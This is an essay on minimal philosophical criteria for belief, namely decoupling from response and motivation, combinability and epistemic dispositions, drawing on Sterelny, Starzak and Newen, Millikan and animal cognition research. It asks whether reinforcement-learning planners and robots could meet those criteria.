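# Minimal Criteria for Belief and Whether Learned Planning Agents Meet Them

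## What belief is, and why a minimal account is wanted

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case. This usage is wider than the everyday one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it implies neither doubt nor reflection, so ordinary adults believe that they have heads and that there is a coffee mug on the desk, though they rarely think about either. Most philosophers count belief among the propositional attitudes, the states of mind a person can have towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, which a person may believe, doubt or hope for.

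Some philosophers hold that a creature can have beliefs without having language. Some of them have proposed minimal criteria for belief, which are short lists of conditions that a creature would have to meet to count as a believer, with no mention of language. They had animals and infants in mind, but the same criteria can be applied to artificial agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it, and to agents built on language models. Whether these agents have beliefs matters for explaining what they do, since "it turned back because it believed the door was locked" is a good explanation only if something in the machine functions as that belief. It also matters for moral status, because some arguments for giving weight to the interests of AI systems start from the premise that they have beliefs and desires.

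### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The usual way of contrasting belief with desire goes back to a story by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, quoted in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine. The mistake is then in his shopping. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it. A belief resembles the detective's record because it ought to match the world and is at fault when it doesn't. A desire resembles the shopping list because it is satisfied when the world matches it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

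On the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. This definition uses the concept of belief, so anyone who accepts it must explain belief before desire. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to judgments of what is good, or to attention. Another rival, which bears directly on machines, is Timothy Schroeder's. Developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, he holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On this theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might have desires. *Desire* rates the theory as the least credible in advance of evidence, since nobody picks up the idea of desire by hearing about reward-based learning, but Schroeder bases his case on neuroscience. Anyone who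 says that a machine wants its rewards because it was trained on them relies on something like Schroeder's theory, and still has to show that the machine represents the thing that earns the reward.

Michael Smith tried to turn the metaphor of direction of fit into a claim about causes, which might serve as a test for belief in an animal or a machine. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when its owner has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes its owner to bring p about. Sobel and Copp think that the test fails. One of their cases is an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle ahead on a hot, dry road. The driver has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, because the look of a puddle dislodges that belief only in someone who takes the appearance to be accurate. But taking an appearance to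 be accurate is already a belief, so the test either gives the wrong answer about the driver or uses the notion of belief to define belief. The test also has trouble with some desires, since a fair-weather fan may sincerely want a team to win and lose that desire on seeing the team fall behind.

Distinguishing beliefs from desires by what they *ought* to do raises a similar difficulty. One might say that a belief ought to be held only if it is true, while a desire may properly be held when what is desired is not yet so. Sobel and Copp point out that this assumes the difference between being true and being satisfied, which direction of fit was supposed to explain.

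Their objections seriously weaken direction of fit as a definition built from scratch, but do much less to weaken it as a description. They also leave open the option of identifying beliefs and desires together, by their roles in a whole system. The practical lesson for machines is that finding an internal quantity that closely tracks the world does not amount to finding a belief, since nearly everything inside a computer program changes when its input changes.

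### Three families of theory

Suppose Mara believes there is milk in the fridge. (The milk example comes from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981).) Philosophers give three main kinds of account of what her belief consists in.

Representationalists answer that Mara has stored a representation with the content that there is milk in the fridge, and that it plays the right role in her thinking. She can use it to draw conclusions and to work out how to get what she wants. Jerry Fodor took the representation to be a sentence in an inner language of thought. Others prefer something like a map, which would explain why one change in belief brings so many others with it. If the carton moves from the shelf to the door on the map, its distance from the eggs changes at once, without any inference. Dretske started with something simpler than sentences or maps. He held that an organism represents a fact when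 it contains a subsystem whose function is to be in a certain condition only if that fact holds. It has beliefs when it has an integrated set of such subsystems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. An advantage of all these views is that they make belief a cause, so the stored item helps to explain why Mara reaches for the fridge door. A persistent difficulty for them is that people seem to have beliefs they have never stored. Mara believes that the fridge holds fewer than fifty cartons, fewer than fifty-one, and so on without end. The common reply is that she believes such things implicitly, because she could quickly derive them from what she has stored.

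Dispositionalists think that how a mind is arranged inside is incidental to what it believes. On their view, Mara believes there is milk in the fridge because she has certain tendencies: she goes to the fridge when she wants white coffee, says yes when someone asks if there is milk, walks past the milk in the shop, and is surprised if the fridge has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the supporting example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles into American life as a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo has beliefs about tax deadlines, even though we know almost nothing about the inside of his head. The classic objection, which goes back at least to Roderick Chisholm, is that no belief taken alone corresponds to a particular set of tendencies. If Mara dislikes milk, or thinks this carton has gone sour, she will leave the fridge shut even though she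 believes there is milk in it. Most later dispositionalists accept this. They include other beliefs and desires in the description, count private reactions such as felt surprise, and no longer try to reduce belief to outward behaviour.

Interpretationists also look to the pattern of behaviour, but they tie belief to how an observer can interpret it. In what Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, the observer treats Mara as a rational agent and works out what she ought to believe, given where she has been and what she is doing (she put the shopping away an hour ago). The observer then works out what she ought to want (she is making porridge) and predicts that she will act to get it. For Dennett, any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this method reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. He insists that belief is still objective, although one can detect it only by using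 the method and seeing how well it predicts. A consequence that is hard to accept is that two incompatible interpretations of Mara may do equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right.

Functionalism overlaps with these families. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four that philosophers often cite. Reflecting on premises leads to belief in what follows from them. Attending to a thing in good conditions leads to belief in its visible properties. Believing that an action would bring about something one desires leads to an intention to act. Believing something leads, in the right conditions, to asserting it. Brian Loar, one of the few to develop functionalism about belief in detail, emphasized perception and action. Of the four, only assertion plainly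 requires a speaker, so a minimal account of belief can begin with the other three.

The family of accounts one accepts affects what one would look for in a machine. A representationalist would look inside the network for the stored item, while a dispositionalist or an interpretationist could settle the matter with a wide enough range of behavioural tests alone.

### The least a believer must have

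A minimal account states the least a system must have to be a believer. It leaves aside much of what makes adult human belief interesting, such as argument, testimony and opinions about other people's opinions.

An account of belief may offer necessary conditions, which every believer meets, or sufficient conditions, which only believers meet. Philosophers who think that a belief is by its nature defective when false have offered only a necessary condition, since they have yet to say what else a state needs to be a belief. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen treat flexible behaviour as the mark of belief in animals. They consider the objection that a creature might store information but be able to use it for only one type of behaviour. Their first reply is that flexibility need not be necessary for belief, because if it is sufficient, they may credit beliefs to the animals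 that show it. That is fair, but it doesn't justify denying beliefs to an animal or a machine because it fails a test. For that, passing the test must be necessary for belief.

The other distinction is between a threshold, where a system either has beliefs or lacks them, and a scale, where its states can be more or less like beliefs. Starzak and Newen defend a scale because, they argue, yes-or-no questions about animals tend to produce either an unbridgeable gap between them and us or a false sameness. Dretske thought that where exactly to draw the line was a dispute about terminology. Robert Stalnaker described a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before grasping what a doctor is, and suggested that at some point along the way the child half believes it. A scale does risk extending belief to more animals merely by redefining the word. Starzak and Newen concede that if frogs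 had beliefs, this ought to be big news and not the result of a new definition. The term "belief-like state" is useful here because it describes a state that meets the criteria to some degree without implying that it is a full belief.

How belief-like a state is differs from how much confidence it involves. Philosophers often measure confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open. Mara may be unsure about the milk and still have a complete, ordinary belief that it is probably there. A program may output a probability of 0.99 from a state that has hardly any of the marks of belief.

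The account under discussion here comes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, and Starzak and Newen developed it further, adding a demand for some internal structure. Its parts are these:

- The system has informational states, whose function is to carry information about how things are or could be, and also motivational states, whose function is to rank possible outcomes or to drive the system towards some of them.
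- Its informational states show decoupling from response, meaning that each bears on many possible actions and fixes none of them by itself.
- They show decoupling from motivation, meaning that they can stay the same while the system's goals or rewards change.
- They have combinability, the capacity to join with other informational states and with different motivational states to produce behaviour.
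- The system has epistemic dispositions, which are tendencies to take in new information, to sort it and to adjust stored information in the light of evidence.

Mara's information about the milk easily meets the criteria. It can lead her to make porridge, feed the cat or leave milk off the shopping list. It remains when she stops liking porridge, and it changes when she finds the carton empty.

### Thermostats and two-year-olds

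A set of criteria for belief can be too permissive. The usual example is a set that counts thermostats as believers, a result the computer scientist John McCarthy willingly accepted. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Dennett similarly describes a thermostat as turning off the boiler once it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, and he applies the intentional stance to clams, apple trees and even lightning.

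McCarthy had sensible reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines. People can seldom observe the full state of a running program, simulating it may be a billion times too slow, and a programmer can often find a fault by asking what false belief the program has. But McCarthy calls these reasons epistemological. They concern the limits of the people describing the machine, and they would be equally good if nothing in it resembled a belief. If a description's usefulness to an observer were enough to establish belief, the lightning in the electrician's example would also count as having beliefs.

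Interpretationists can adopt a stricter criterion for belief without giving up their approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett holds that a believer's behaviour must be complex and hard to predict from physics or from knowledge of its design, but fairly simple to predict once one ascribes beliefs to it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and it is not credible that a purely chemical explanation would group just those episodes together. The paper contrasts the animal with a thermostat, whose behaviour can all be explained by one simple mechanism. A stricter criterion of this kind makes belief depend on how good the rival explanations are. It also counts a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer as a believer, which Dennett accepts.

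The minimal account excludes the thermostat because of how it works inside. In an old-fashioned model, a metal strip bends with the temperature and closes a switch. Turning the dial changes the temperature at which the switch closes, but not how the strip bends, so the strip's response to temperature is arguably slightly decoupled from motivation. But the bend does only one job, there is no other information for it to combine with, and no evidence could lead the device to correct a warped strip. A single criterion is therefore too easy to meet, and the account needs its criteria to work together. It also excludes some living things, such as certain marine bacteria containing magnets that line up with the Earth's field and guide them down to water with little oxygen. Dretske allowed that the magnets represent a direction, but denied that the bacteria have full beliefs because they lack a wider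 set of representational systems and do not learn by association.

Criteria can also demand too much. Donald Davidson held that a believer must have the concept of belief, and so must understand that beliefs can be false. Many developmental psychologists think that children reach this understanding at three or later, although some experiments suggest an earlier age. If they are right, Davidson's condition implies that a two-year-old who goes straight to the cupboard where the biscuits are has no beliefs about biscuits, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "seemingly implausible". A defender of Davidson could accept this result and reserve the word "belief" for speakers, but would then need another word for whatever leads the child to the right cupboard, and would face the same questions about which animals and machines have it. A minimal account is therefore useful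 even to someone who accepts the result, though perhaps under a different name.

### Words for machines that learn

Applying the criteria to artificial agents takes a small technical vocabulary. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. Suppose that engineers train a robot to fetch Mara's milk. The reward is a number that the training program issues, say 1 when a carton reaches the table and 0 at every other step. The robot's policy is the rule that settles which action it takes in each situation, or how probable each action is. The value of a situation is the total reward to expect from there on if the robot follows its policy, and engineers usually make later rewards count for less:

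V = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the carton is certain to reach the table on the third step, the value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.81. An action value is the same sum when the agent takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards.

A world model is a learned component that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action in a given situation, for instance that pulling the fridge door will bring the carton into view. Planning means using these predictions to compare courses of action, and a learned planner is an agent that plans with a world model. Some learned planners do this when choosing how to act, by predicting the results of possible sequences of actions and picking the most promising one. Others use the model during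 training to generate simulated experience that improves the policy, and may afterwards act from the policy alone.

A model-free agent acts from stored action values or a stored policy, without the predictions. A model-free robot in front of the fridge might have the number 0.81 attached to "pull the door" and no information about what pulling the door will reveal. Suppose Mara's household gives up milk and the engineers switch the reward to juice. The model-free robot's numbers sum up a history of rewards for milk, so it has to learn new ones by trial. Given the new reward rule, a planner whose model covers the whole fridge could work out how to fetch the juice on its first attempt. This makes planners more promising candidates for belief, at least in principle. How well a real system separates its predictions from its rewards depends on how its engineers built and trained it.

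In decision problems where some facts are hidden, engineers use the term "belief state" for a probability distribution over those facts given past observations, such as 0.7 for milk in the fridge and 0.3 for milk in the cellar. A belief state may not be a belief in the philosopher's sense. A machine could compute the distribution perfectly and use it only to switch on a lamp whenever the probability of milk in the fridge passes 0.5. That machine would be much closer to the thermostat than to Mara.

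## Information that is not tied to one response

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Sterelny describes a series of increasingly complex control systems leading up to belief, and asks how the benefits of each could have outweighed its drawbacks for an animal's ancestors. The simplest system links one cue to one response, while the most complex contains states that are "relevant to many possible actions, but functionally specific to none" (quoted in Starzak and Newen).

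The series draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's proposal that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* explains that complexity here means variation that matters to the organism. Variation in a pond that makes no difference to a frog is therefore not complexity for the frog.

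### From one cue to many uses

A detection system registers a single cue and sets off a single behaviour. In Sterelny's example, a striking toad's head pushes air in front of it, the gust moves sensory hairs on a cockroach, and the cockroach runs. Nothing between the gust and the running has to register that there is a toad. The cockroach also runs from plenty of harmless gusts, but this does it little harm, whereas failing to run from a toad can kill it.

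This works as long as enough of the gusts come from predators. Sterelny calls an environment transparent when it has "simple and reliable correspondences between sensory cues and functional properties", so that something easy to sense goes with something that matters. In a translucent environment, things that matter in the same way can look different, and things that matter in different ways can look alike. In an opaque one, nothing the animal can easily sense is a simple or reliable guide to what it should do. Spurrett mentions moths, whose habit of approaching light became harmful once there were candles. That harm is accidental, but other organisms cause much opacity by producing misleading signals, and Sterelny calls such environments hostile.

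Cuckoos lay eggs in reed warblers' nests. A warbler that relied on egg size alone to detect them would be easy to fool, so warblers also respond to the timing of the egg and to sightings of cuckoos. Sterelny calls this use of several cues for one fact "robust tracking". It makes the bird more accurate, but the bird still uses all the information for one decision, whether to accept or reject the egg.

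Response breadth means that one fact can lead to several behaviours. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert, depending on the circumstances.

Sterelny thinks that belief-like states can evolve where robust tracking and response breadth occur together. The animal then has a fairly lasting internal state that draws on several sources of information and helps to determine more than one behaviour. He calls this a decoupled representation. Spurrett stresses that a state can be belief-like even if the animal cannot introspect on it or draw more than modest inferences from it.

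According to Sterelny, selection would favor such a state because true beliefs are a "fuel for success", a store of information that helps the animal in many different actions. A bird that has learned where a stream is can use that information both to drink and to bathe. A guest post on a philosophy blog, *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, offers a different reason: deciding by means of representations can be more efficient than relying on reflexes in some circumstances.

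### The ant and the plover

Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, but Starzak and Newen think these ants clearly don't believe that the nestmates are dead. The ant responds to the smell of oleic acid, which a decaying body gives off, and anyone who knows that the ant has registered the smell can predict almost exactly what it will do next. The ant does adjust its movements to the situation, but Starzak and Newen count those adjustments as further triggered responses. Mara's behavior can't be predicted this precisely from her belief about the milk alone, because what she does also depends on what else she believes and wants.

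An animal that learns can still tie information to one response, as the ant does with its inborn routine. The piping plover, a small shorebird, is an example. When a predator approaches on foot and a nest is nearby, the plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. Plovers learn whom to treat as a predator, and they come to regard particular people as harmless if those people have approached the nest before without attacking it. This learning changes which intruders trigger the display, but the bird's information about an intruder still only determines whether it performs the display. Starzak and Newen therefore class the bird's representation of predators as a pushmi-pullyu representation, a single state that both reports a fact and directs a response.

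The bird would show evidence of decoupling if it used what it had learned in behaviour that was not part of the original learning. If a plover learned that a certain walker was harmless, and then began feeding close to her because foxes kept their distance from people, it would be a much better candidate for a belief about the walker.

The general point about learning seems right to me only if one keeps it apart from the verdict on the plover, which is shakier.

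Starzak and Newen describe the display as the bird's only reaction to a predator *under these circumstances*, with the predator on foot and a nest close by. But every animal has only one response to anything if the circumstances are described narrowly enough. If the same plover met the same dog with no nest to protect and flew off, recognising the dog would lead to different behaviour on different occasions.

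### Counting responses

In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, a review of Sterelny's book, Papineau (2004) raises a related worry about the vervet. Instead of one state, "martial eagle", with three possible effects, the monkey may have three finer states, "eagle far away", "eagle in the middle distance" and "eagle about to strike", each with its own response. In that case the monkey just makes more distinctions than the cockroach does. Sterelny anticipated this in a footnote, replying that the representation of a martial eagle as such is still not tied to any specific response. Papineau calls this "fair enough", but the reply helps only if the monkey has such a representation. If it has three separate detectors, "martial eagle as such" may exist only in the observer's description.

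Vervet monkeys are Sterelny's first example of response breadth, but Starzak and Newen use them as an example of its absence. Drawing on Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth's fieldwork, Starzak and Newen say that vervets' representations of eagles, snakes and leopards are tightly coupled to specific escape responses, although the monkeys use information about social relations for many different actions. These writers needn't disagree about what the monkeys do, because whether hiding and heightened alertness are two responses to an eagle or two parts of one defence depends on how one sorts behaviour.

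Papineau prefers to ask whether a representation leads to different responses when combined with different motivational states. An animal that recognises a fruit tree may shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. He expects this test to give a clearer result, since the tree's contribution stays the same while the animal's needs change. But a determined sceptic could again credit the animal with two states, "shade here" and "food here". Papineau describes a real case of such separation in frogs, which use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from looming threats. Damage to the frog's visual system can impair some of these abilities without impairing others. This looks like the right kind of evidence, because it bears on whether one state guides several kinds of behaviour, which we can't settle just by classifying the behaviour.

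Learning experiments can also help show whether information is tied to one response. In stimulus-response conditioning, an animal comes to press a lever whenever a bell rings, hungry or not. In response-outcome conditioning, it also learns what pressing produces, so it presses only when it wants the food. A rat that learns this way might press a lever at the sound of the bell when hungry and pull a chain at the same sound when thirsty. Papineau counts its representation of the bell as decoupled. He also remarks that a range of responses alone requires less than this, since an animal limited to stimulus-response conditioning could learn to do one thing on seeing a distant fruit tree and another on seeing a near one.

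These choices affect which animals qualify. Sterelny conjectured that genuine decoupled representations may have appeared only when great apes began to track one another's states of mind. Papineau expects them to be far more widespread and thinks rats have some.

But Papineau also finds firmly coupled information in rats. In experiments by Tony Dickinson, rats stopped pressing a lever if food arrived just as often when they didn't press it. They kept pressing if a brief flash came each time before the food that arrived without pressing, apparently because the flash accounted for that food. The rats showed this fine sensitivity to cause and effect only by pressing levers, and Sterelny declined to call it decoupled. Papineau agrees and suggests why. The information that pressing yields food may just be the rat's tendency to press when hungry, in which case it could not guide anything else.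 A single rat may therefore have a decoupled representation of a bell and a coupled one of what a lever does, so it is a mistake to ask whether the rat as a whole is decoupled.

### Is decoupling too common to mark belief?

Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, fails to capture what is belief-like about beliefs. He also argues that, properly understood, it is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. If he is right on both counts, even a jellyfish could pass the test, and passing it would not show that an animal has beliefs.

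An animal's body clock illustrates the complaint. In a comment on *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Bill Skaggs suggested that the most primitive kind of representation may be circadian rhythms, in which levels of specific molecules represent the time of day. A body clock affects sleep, feeding and much else, so it is not tied to one response, and light resets it when it drifts. Yet it would be odd to say that a fly believes it is dusk merely because its clock has reached a certain phase.

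Whether decoupling goes back to the earliest nervous systems depends partly on what those systems did. In *An option space for early neural evolution*, Jékely, Keijzer and Godfrey-Smith (2015) distinguish models on which nervous systems connect senses to movement from models on which they coordinate the parts of a many-celled body, especially muscles. They argue that biologists need both. A state that coordinates muscles might well take part in both feeding and fleeing, but that would not make it information about food or predators. Christensen's claim of ubiquity is therefore more plausible if "decoupled" means only "involved in many behaviours" than if the state must also track a particular fact and lead to different actions depending on what else the animal has registered.

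The main reply to Christensen is a thesis by Walmsley (2022), who argues that Sterelny's account needs no major revision. Walmsley concedes that Sterelny said little about how simple control shades into complex control. He also accepts, in response to a separate criticism by Akins and Pollon, that behaviour often involves ongoing coordination, with no sharp boundary between input and output. This makes responses difficult to count, because an animal that continuously adjusts its course while watching an eagle does not produce clearly separate responses.

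Still, Christensen's objection does limited damage to the minimal account of belief. It counts against the claim that decoupling from response is sufficient for belief, but decoupling could still be necessary. The account also requires combinability and epistemic dispositions, and a body clock has little or none of either.

Sterelny offered his theory partly as a contribution to the dispute over eliminativism, the view that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a badly mistaken theory of the mind. He held that such talk commits us at least to decoupled representations and to representations of the targets of our actions, and he explained how both could have evolved. In *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, Stich (2004) replied that, as far as he knew, no eliminativist had ever denied that we have them. Stich's most charitable reading was that Sterelny had discovered and solved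 a new problem about how such states could evolve. Sterelny also said that everyday psychology gets less right than Fodor and Dretske suppose. Stich asked what it gets wrong and could find no answer in the book.

None of this counts against decoupling as a criterion, though a further question from Stich comes closer to doing so. Sterelny relies on the idea of representation throughout, but only near the end does he say that several natural relations, rather than a single one, can make a state *about* something. If he is right, the cockroach's hairs and the monkey's recognition of an eagle may carry information in different senses, so anyone applying the criterion has to specify how the state in question tracks the fact.

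### Errors, cheap and expensive

Sterelny also predicted that selection should favour reliability once a state is no longer tied to a particular behaviour. When a state drives only one behaviour, he argued, selection can favour a mechanism that makes more errors, provided that they do little harm. Without that tie, there is no longer a reason to prefer one kind of error to another. A false alarm about an eagle, for example, may do little harm if the monkey only looks up, but a lot if it abandons a meal.

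Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, tested this with a simple model. Take two mechanisms for detecting predators. The calm one misses 10 per cent of predators and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless occasions. The jumpy one misses 5 per cent and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent. A correct response is worth 1 unit of fitness, a needless escape 0.5, and staying put in front of a predator 0.1. If a predator is present half the time, the expected payoffs are:

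Calm: 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.9425

Jumpy: 0.5 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9525

The jumpy mechanism does better, as Sterelny would expect. But if a predator is present only 1 per cent of the time, the calm one does better, by 0.974 to 0.950, although each error is as harmful as before. With these numbers, the two do equally well when predators are present about 36 per cent of the time. Autzen concludes that Sterelny's claim, if taken as fully general, commits the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. To correct it, one has to weight the harm of each error by how often the occasion for it arises.

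On states that are free of one behaviour, Autzen partly vindicates Sterelny. Suppose that a mechanism improves, so that it detects an extra fraction d of the predators that are present. The gain in fitness is

gain = p × d × (a − b) × (value of escaping − value of staying put)

where p is how often a predator is present, a is the probability of escaping when the mechanism registers a predator, and b is the probability of escaping when it doesn't. Both values are for occasions when a predator is there. As long as a is greater than b, better detection pays. But a − b is 1 when the state fixes the behaviour and smaller when it doesn't, so loosening the link *weakens* the pressure for reliability. If the animal is equally likely to escape either way, the pressure vanishes.

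This looks like a problem for Sterelny, but Autzen's model omits the benefit that decoupling is supposed to bring. In the model, the animal's other information affects which action it takes but doesn't make that action suit the situation any better. A real monkey that hides when there is cover and watches when there isn't benefits from the looser link between recognition and response. It may also use the same recognition for several purposes, and accuracy could help with each. How strongly selection favors accuracy in decoupled states remains an open question, and an accurate state may still be tightly coupled to one response.

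### Information stored for later

Suppose a bird hides a nut and returns for it a month later. Scrub-jays are the usual example. The bird did not use the information when storing it, so the memory seems decoupled. Yet the memory may only ever bring the bird back to food. If that is possible, decoupling and flexible behaviour can occur separately, and neither is a safe test for the other.

Philosophers use "decoupled" in more than one way. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a popular requirement that a representation be independent of any specific stimulus. The bird's memory meets this requirement because it guides the bird when the nut is out of sight. But a representation can be independent of a stimulus without being decoupled from response. For example, a kitchen timer keeps its setting after the cook lets go of the dial, but the setting can only make the timer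 ring.

The memory is better than the timer in that the bird has to combine it with information about where it is now to find a route, so the same memory produces different flights from different perches. Starzak and Newen reply to the objection similarly, saying that it is certainly wrong to deny such birds any flexibility, and they call the memory belief-like. That seems reasonable for the memory of the nut, provided one doesn't count the month's delay as evidence of belief. The case for belief would be stronger if the bird also used its memory to choose a fresh hiding place or to keep a rival away from the old one.

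### What would count as evidence

Testing for response breadth requires picking out a piece of information first and then finding out which behaviours it can help to guide. A large repertoire of behaviours proves little. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on Sterelny's book, disputes his remark that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response". It argues that one animal might choose from many options on the basis of immediate stimuli that each have a specific function, while another might use long-term memory and a decoupled representation to choose between two. These are good reasons not to judge by the number of behaviours an animal displays. They have less force if one counts the behaviours that a particular state *could* help to guide, because the first animal then has many narrow states and the second has a broad one that we have seen used only once.

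In the most telling experiment, a system learns something in one task and is tested in another that it has never practised with that information. Dickinson's rats would meet this criterion better if they used what they learned about the lever's effect in some way other than pressing it. An experimenter can address the worry about finer distinctions by keeping the cue fixed and varying something else. For example, a monkey could see the same eagle at the same distance, once with cover nearby and once without. Interfering with the state itself, where possible, also helps. If one intervention changes several behaviours, each as we would expect if that piece of information had changed, those behaviours probably depend on a shared state. A general disturbance, such as making the animal drowsy, would also change many behaviours, but not in that pattern.

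The same tests apply to a machine. Suppose Mara's milk-fetching robot learns that the fridge door jams. If it merely pulls harder, it is like the plover. But suppose that, with no further training, it also brings milk from the cellar when Mara is in a hurry, and leaves the fridge door ajar when it expects to need it again soon. If engineers then altered only its record that the door jams, and all three behaviours changed to match, they would have good evidence that the robot uses one piece of information in several ways.

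## Separating information from motivation

Imagine a foraging robot that keeps one number for each place it knows, and its number for the orchard is 0.9. The robot heads for the orchard when nothing better is close, goes back there after an interruption, spends extra battery charge on the climb, and chases other robots away from the trees. The number influences many actions without determining any of them, so it is decoupled from response. But it doesn't record facts about the orchard separately from their value to the robot. A place with a 90 per cent chance of having something worth 1 would get the same number as a place certain to have something worth 0.9. If apples became worthless, the number would be wrong, and the robot would have no other record of where the apples are.

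The minimal account requires beliefs to be decoupled from motivation in order to exclude cases like this. If the robot believed something about the orchard, it would still believe it after losing interest in apples.

### Pushmi-pullyu representations

In Anscombe's example, a shopping list directs the shopper, while a detective's record describes what the shopper buys. *Pushmi-pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) proposes that some representations "face both these ways at once". An ant that smells oleic acid on a dead nestmate is a clear case, because the same state both represents that a dead nestmate is there and directs the ant to carry it out of the nest.

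A pushmi-pullyu representation is a single state that both describes and instructs, rather than a fact and an instruction stored side by side. If the ant could use the factual part for something else, say to avoid a part of the nest where many ants had died, it would have a separate description with an instruction attached. Showing that an animal has gone beyond pushmi-pullyu representations therefore requires evidence that it uses the factual part without the instruction.

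Millikan also gives a reason why an animal might manage with only pushmi-pullyu representations. States that only describe the world and states that only set goals are useless to an animal unless it can combine them through practical inference. A pushmi-pullyu representation leads directly to action, without that inference.

Starzak and Newen treat belief as an informational state without motivational content because, unlike the ant's response to a smell, a belief alone isn't enough to predict what its owner will do. If someone's belief that the sun is shining included a motivation to go to the beach, knowing that they had this belief would be enough to predict that they would more likely than not go.

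A representation can fail this requirement without being pushmi-pullyu like the ant's. The orchard number directs no particular response, but the robot still can't use the fact without the value.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, raises a difficulty for Millikan's wider theory, a form of teleosemantics, which explains what a representation is about by appeal to biological functions. Artiga argues that if the core of teleosemantics is right and simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then all representations must be. In that case not even humans have purely informational states, and a criterion that no human meets is no use as a criterion for belief. But one can instead reject that conclusion and count it against the theory. Mara keeps her information about the milk after she loses her taste for porridge, whereas the ant's response to a smell has no separate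 informational part that could persist when its motivation changed. A theory of content that doesn't distinguish these cases misses a real difference. One can test for that difference by changing what the creature wants, without first settling how representations get their content.

### Complete separation or separation by degrees

Peter Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, argues that many invertebrates have a psychology of beliefs, desires and planning that resembles ours in basic respects. His main examples are navigating insects and spiders. Still, his standard for belief is strict. As Starzak and Newen describe his view, beliefs must be fully decoupled from motivational states, and some species behave more flexibly than others because of differences in working memory, not because their states are more belief-like.

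A mind that meets this standard could be very simple. *Practical reasoning in a modular mind* describes one in which the strongest current desire, for some outcome P, starts a search for a belief of the form "if Q, then P". When the system finds one, it checks whether it already has a motor routine for Q. A belief in this system does not motivate action by itself. The belief "if I follow this scent, I reach food" can go unused for a week until food becomes what the animal most wants.

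*On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems* (2008) tries to reduce Carruthers's thesis about insects to absurdity by asking whether other information-processing systems, natural or artificial, have the same architecture. This works against anyone who already finds it absurd to credit an artefact with beliefs, but it can't help decide whether an artefact that learns and plans has them.

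Starzak and Newen treat belief as a matter of degree, and they object to the demand that information and motivation be completely separate. They think it more plausible, on evolutionary grounds, that decoupling came about gradually than that states are either fully coupled or fully decoupled.

The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks. Flight presumably evolved in small steps, yet a sparrow's flight is not partial, so gradual evolution need not leave intermediate cases behind. A separate store of information also need not develop from a mixed one. An animal could keep its old pushmi-pullyu representations and gain a small separate store, at first for a few landmarks and later also for food and shelter. Carruthers could accept that its capacity for belief grew gradually in this way, because each of its states would still be either wholly mixed or wholly separate.

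Starzak and Newen argue that decoupling comes in degrees, and one of their main examples is the contrast between a vervet monkey's information about predators and its information about social relations. These differ in how far they are decoupled from response, but decoupling from motivation might still be all or nothing. A bird's memory of a hidden nut is closer to the evidence they need, because it may combine with hunger and few other motives. Even so, a memory that serves only hunger could be a plain record of where the nut is, separate from any motive.

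A better argument for degrees starts from cases we can describe. Suppose an animal puts the chance of food on the left-hand path at 0.9. After it eats its fill, its estimate drops to 0.7, although it has no new evidence about the path. Its information depends partly on what it wants, but isn't lost in a single value, as the robot's information about the orchard is. People do something similar when they judge a thing likelier because they hope for it. If such influence were enough to stop a state from being a belief, few humans would have beliefs about their own prospects.

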